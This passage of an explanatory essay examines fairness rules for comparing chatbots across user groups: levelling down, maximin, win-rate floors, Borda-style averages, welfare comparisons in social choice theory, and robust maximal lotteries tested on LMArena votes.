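Equal win rates mean that the model won the same share of comparisons in each group. The groups may still not benefit equally, because a group can be worse off overall with a model that wins 60% of its comparisons if the losses are large enough.

A developer can also close a gap without improving any answers. If a model wins 70% in G and 50% in H, the developer could make the rates equal by adding mistakes to its answers to G until it wins only 50% there. Philosophers call this levelling down. It could help H if both groups were using the chatbot to apply for the same jobs, since G's applications would get worse. But giving someone in G worse advice on treating a burn wouldn't help anyone in H.

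Formal versions of the equality rule don't exclude levelling down. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, train reward models under a cap on the differences between groups:

largest value, over all pairs of groups, of |q_i − q_j| ≤ γ

Here q_i is the average probability that the reward model gives to the preferred answer in group i's comparisons, and γ is the largest difference allowed. A reward model could meet this cap by making worse predictions for the group it predicts best. Choi and colleagues discourage this by also minimising the overall prediction error. In a test on American employment data, the cap reduced the largest difference between groups from 3.7 points to 0.7. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but that can happen even when accuracy falls for a small group.

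Reporting the lowest group's score together with a fairness measure makes levelling down visible. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports the lowest group's alignment score alongside a fairness index that equals 1 whenever all groups receive the same reward, however low.

### The highest worst-group win rate

A developer who maximises the lowest win rate has no reason to level down, because levelling down can't raise that rate. Economists call this rule maximin, and MaxMin-RLHF borrows it from egalitarian theories, which judge a society by how its worst-off members fare.

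The group with the lowest win rate may not be the worst off. The model may beat the reference model least often in that group because the reference model already serves it well. Chance also tends to push the lowest measured win rate below that group's true rate.

Maximin can also lower other groups' win rates by more than it raises the worst-off group's. In the opening table, choosing B over C raises H's win rate by 3 points and lowers G's by 10. *APPA* describes a related problem in training. A method that optimises only for the worst group at each step discards the other groups' rewards, and learning may stall once the worst group improves.

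### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, explains what these rules need. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning people's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking can meet all four of these mild conditions: it works for any set of rankings, it follows unanimous preferences, it ranks each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair, and no one person dictates the result.

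The economist Amartya Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, explains that information comparing how well off people are removes the impossibility, even if it only shows who is better off than whom. Knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not remove it.

Different fairness rules require different comparisons. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, restates results on this from 1980 and other work of that period. Maximin requires comparable levels of benefit, so that we can tell whether a member of H is better off with one model than a member of G is with another. Adding up benefits requires comparable units, so that we can tell whether G's members gain more from a change than H's members lose. The next table shows the difference with invented benefits from two models.

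| | Model A (G, H) | Model B (G, H) | Maximin picks | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 4, 6 | 5, 3 | A | A |
| Add 5 to H's figures | 4, 11 | 5, 8 | B | A |
| Multiply G's figures by 4 | 16, 6 | 20, 3 | A | B |

In every row, G prefers B and H prefers A. Adding 5 to H's figures changes which group is worse off, so maximin picks a different model, but H still loses 3 units by switching to B. Multiplying G's figures by 4 makes G's gain from B larger than H's loss, so B has the higher sum.

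Pairwise comparisons can't show which row is right. The first two rows would produce identical votes, because comparisons don't reveal each group's zero point. The third row would produce the same votes too, if G's choices were a quarter as consistent as in the first. Win rates therefore allow comparisons of vote shares across groups, since 60 votes out of 100 is a larger share than 50 out of 100 in any group, but they don't provide comparable levels or units.

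Evaluators may not need exact comparisons of welfare. Sen observes that we can be confident Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, without putting everyone's feelings on a precise common scale. In the first row, A has the higher sum as long as one of G's units is worth less than three of H's. An evaluator confident that the units differ by at most a factor of two could therefore choose A.

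### No group below 50%

The 50% floor doesn't require comparing welfare between groups, because each group only compares the new model with the old one. If ties count as half a win, the floor effectively lets each group veto changes that lose more of its comparisons than they win. This protects groups from changes that most of their members dislike.

The veto can block a model that would raise a group's average benefit, and it can allow one that seriously harms a large minority. Each additional group also adds another possible veto. If a model truly wins 55% of comparisons in each of 20 groups, and each group supplies 100 comparisons without ties, there is about a 94% chance that at least one group's measured win rate will fall below 50%.

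The floor also doesn't show whether the service is good enough. Roberts points out that even full comparisons of welfare levels and differences can't distinguish a society in abject poverty from one with unlimited riches, because adding the same amount to everyone's welfare leaves all those comparisons unchanged. To set a minimum level of service, evaluators need an independent standard, such as whether people can use the answer, rather than a 50% win rate against an old model.

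### The highest average

Maximising the average win rate counts every win equally, so it is not the same as maximising total benefit. Roberts describes a partial defence for someone who wants to maximise total benefit but knows only how each person ranks the options. They have no reason to expect a step up one person's ranking to bring more benefit than a step up another's. It is then reasonable to use the Borda rule, which gives each person's last choice 0 points, the next choice 1 point and so on, and adds up the points.

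A model's average win rate over a pool of opponents is a Borda score, as Halpern and colleagues explain, so Roberts's defence applies to it. But evaluators usually do have further information. They know that correcting a dangerous medical answer matters more than improving the tone of an email, and an average win rate does not reflect this.

Halpern and colleagues also note that Borda scores favour answers that many people find acceptable. Suppose 45% of users rank three models in the order A, B, C, another 45% rank them C, B, A, and the remaining 10% put B first and are evenly split on the other two. B wins 55% of comparisons against each rival and has the highest average win rate, although only 10% of users rank it first. B is a sensible compromise here, but the usual criticism is that the same rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

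### The case for counting heads

Even if win rates don't measure benefit, one could still argue that decisions should be based on headcounts. Everyone's vote counts the same, and nobody has to judge whether one person's frustration is worse than another's. Sen quotes the economist Lionel Robbins, who denied in 1938 that such judgments had a scientific basis: "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Headcounts can also expose a problem that a developer might overlook. If an update wins 58% of comparisons overall but 35% among people over 55, most of the older group's votes favour the old model, whatever the developer believes is good for them.

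This last point is a strong reason to publish group win rates. But the principle of one person, one vote supports the overall win rate better than it supports the group rules. If G has 10,000 members and H has 100, an average that weights the groups equally counts each vote in H a hundred times as much as each vote in G. Under maximin, votes in G don't count whenever H has the lower rate. There may be good reasons to protect a small group this way, but they depend on what its members stand to lose, which headcounts don't measure.

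Sen considers voting natural for elections and committees but unsuitable for judging social welfare. Votes leave out the interests of people who don't take part, who here might include those who gave up on chatbots after bad experiences. Votes also don't directly compare how well off different people are. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, accepts that social choice doesn't always need welfare comparisons in the narrow sense, but defends a revised version of the claim that it does.

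Welfare can also be compared without knowing people's mental states. Sen prefers to compare what people are able to do, because people in lasting deprivation may adjust their desires to what seems possible, so their satisfaction can hide how badly off they are. For a chatbot, that could mean checking whether people in each group managed to complete a benefits application with its help.

### Maximal lotteries

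Some of the problems with group win rates come from the fixed reference model and from preferences that don't form a ranking. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, by Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, avoids both by adapting a voting method from the 1960s. The calculation starts with a margin for each pair of models:

margin of i over j = (wins for i − wins for j) / (wins for i + wins for j)

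A margin of 0.6 means i wins 80% of the comparisons, and a margin of −0.6 means it wins 20%. The margins for all pairs form a table called the margin matrix.

A lottery assigns each model a probability, such as two-thirds for Model 1 and one-third for Model 2. Its win rate against an opponent is:

win rate against j = 1/2 + 1/2 × (sum over i of p_i × margin of i over j)

Here p_i is the probability that the lottery picks model i. A maximal lottery is one whose lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible.

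No lottery can guarantee a win rate above 50% against every model. If one did, it would also win more than half its comparisons against any mixture of models, including a copy of itself, against which it must win exactly half. For a single population, some lottery always guarantees 50%, even when preferences form a cycle. For example, if three equal factions rank three models in a cycle, the maximal lottery gives each model a one-third chance.

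The result also doesn't depend on how many near-copies a developer releases. An exact copy of a model splits that model's probability with it, and the other models' probabilities stay the same.

### Robust lotteries

A lottery with a 50% win rate across the whole population can still do badly in one group. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximize the lowest win rate against any opponent in any group. That lowest win rate still can't exceed 50%, because a lottery would tie with an identical one in every group. When groups disagree, the highest achievable value may be below 50%.

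They illustrate this with English and Spanish speakers who compare three models.

| Pair | Margin among English speakers | Margin among Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 over Model 2 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Model 2 over Model 3 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Model 1 over Model 3 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

English speakers prefer Model 1 to the other two models, so their maximal lottery always picks it. Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle, so their maximal lottery gives each model a one-third chance. The next table shows the results for both groups under each of these lotteries and under the robust lottery, which gives Model 1 a two-thirds chance and Model 2 a one-third chance.

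| Lottery | English speakers: win rate against Models 1, 2, 3 | Spanish speakers: win rate against Models 1, 2, 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 only | 50%, 80%, 80% | 50%, 80%, 20% | 20% |
| One-third each | 30%, 50%, 70% | 50%, 50%, 50% | 30% |
| Two-thirds Model 1, one-third Model 2 | 40%, 70%, 80% | 40%, 70%, 40% | 40% |

The robust lottery leaves out Model 3. Models 2 and 3 are equally weak against Model 1 among English speakers, but Model 2 beats Model 3 among Spanish speakers, where Model 1 is weak.

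An ordinary maximal lottery for the combined population can change abruptly with group sizes. If 51% of the votes come from English speakers, it always picks Model 1. At 49%, the cycle appears in the combined margins, and Model 1's probability drops to just under half. The robust lottery doesn't change, because it protects both groups whatever their size.

If one model wins at least half its comparisons against every rival in every group, a robust lottery can always select that model and guarantee a win rate of at least 50% in every group.

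### Preference reversals on LMArena

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 37,109 votes about 23 models from Chatbot Arena, which was then called LMArena. They grouped the votes by prompt language (English, Polish, Russian or Chinese). The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided its probability between Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

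On votes held back from the calculation, robust lotteries raised the win rates of the worst-performing groups and modestly lowered those of the best-performing ones. The same happened with HUMAINE's ethnic groups. On LMArena, the ordinary lottery's overall win rate was about 6 points lower on the held-back votes than on the votes used to choose it, while the robust lottery's was about 2 points lower. Less of the robust lottery's apparent success therefore came from chance.

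Khalaf and colleagues also looked for preference reversals, in which two groups disagree about which of two models they prefer. For each pair of models, they calculated the chance that two groups, drawn in proportion to their number of comparisons, would disagree. This chance was 42% to 47% for the five most disputed pairs.

| Pair | Reversal rate | Languages preferring the first | Languages preferring the second |
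|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Opus 4 | 46.7% | Chinese (5), Polish (17), Russian (10) | English (54) |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 | 45.3% | Chinese (8), Polish (13), Russian (13) | English (64) |
| Mistral Medium, Llama 4 Maverick | 44.3% | English (127) | Chinese (19), Polish (30), Russian (14) |
| o4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.9% | English (115) | Chinese (10), Polish (28), Russian (11) |
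| Qwen3 30B, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41.5% | Chinese (10), Polish (20) | English (64), Russian (8) |

These rates reach their maximum of 50% when the comparisons divide equally between languages that prefer one model and languages that prefer the other, however slight each preference is. Rates of 42% to 47% therefore don't mean that this share of voters disagreed. English supplied about 70% of the votes, so the rate tends to be highest when every other language disagrees with English. The measure itself thus partly produces the pattern of English against the rest.

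The numbers of comparisons are also very small. If two models were equally good in all four languages, and no language's votes were tied, at least one language would still disagree with the others seven times out of eight by chance. These five pairs are the most extreme of 253. They are a good reason to collect more votes in Polish, Russian and Chinese, but weak evidence that speakers of those languages prefer different models.

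### What a lottery still leaves out

Robust lotteries don't need a fixed reference model or transitive preferences, but they are still based on how often each model wins. If Spanish speakers lost ten times as much by getting Model 1 instead of Model 3, the margins could stay the same, and the lottery would then be unchanged.

A group that votes less consistently gets less protection, because its preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose half of the Spanish speakers' votes are random clicks. Their margins shrink from 0.6 to 0.3, and the robust lottery raises Model 1's probability from 67% to 75%. As a result, the lottery's win rate against Model 3, measured by the Spanish speakers' real preferences, falls from 40% to 35%.

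### What a mixture means for one user

A lottery's win rate is an average over answers from different models, but each question gets only one answer. Against Model 3, the robust lottery wins 40% of the time for Spanish speakers because it has a two-thirds chance of using Model 1, which wins 20% of the time, and a one-third chance of using Model 2, which wins 80%. If the service assigns each person a model permanently, everyone starts with the same chance of getting each model, but two-thirds of Spanish speakers end up with Model 1, which loses to Model 3 in 80% of their group's comparisons. Drawing a new model for each question spreads the losing answers more evenly across users, but the chatbot's style may keep changing.

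A developer could instead offer users every model that has a positive probability in the lottery and let them choose. Khalaf and colleagues regard these models as a set of complementary winners. Choosing probably suits users better than a random draw, as long as they can tell which model is good for them. The 40% guarantee doesn't cover this approach, because people won't choose the models in the lottery's proportions.

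If the service knows a user's group, it can also use a different lottery for each group. In the example, it could give English speakers Model 1 and Spanish speakers an equal mixture, which would guarantee 50% in both groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) illustrates the possible gain with two equally common types of user and two answers. Each type gets a utility of 1 from its favourite answer and 0 from the other. Any single lottery gives an average utility of 0.5, while giving each type its favourite gives 1.

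Separate lotteries are harder to arrange when groups overlap, because someone in two groups, such as an older Spanish speaker, can receive only one lottery. Brodkey and colleagues designed an algorithm that combines the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to and learns from one comparison per person. With enough data, no single lottery beats its result by more than a small margin within any group. They assume that the Bradley–Terry model describes every person and that everyone chooses equally consistently to turn this into a guarantee about benefit. The guarantee then has the same limit that Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population, so a group could still get as little as 40% of the benefit of its best single lottery when β is 5.

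Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, so they could measure benefit directly. For each method, they looked at the group where it did worst. The best single lottery for that group would have provided 8% more benefit than their algorithm did on average, and 28% more than a method that used one lottery for everyone. But they compare each group's benefit only with what the best single lottery could provide for that group. If the best available answer is worth 0.9 to G and 0.3 to H, the algorithm could match that standard in both groups and still serve H much worse than G.
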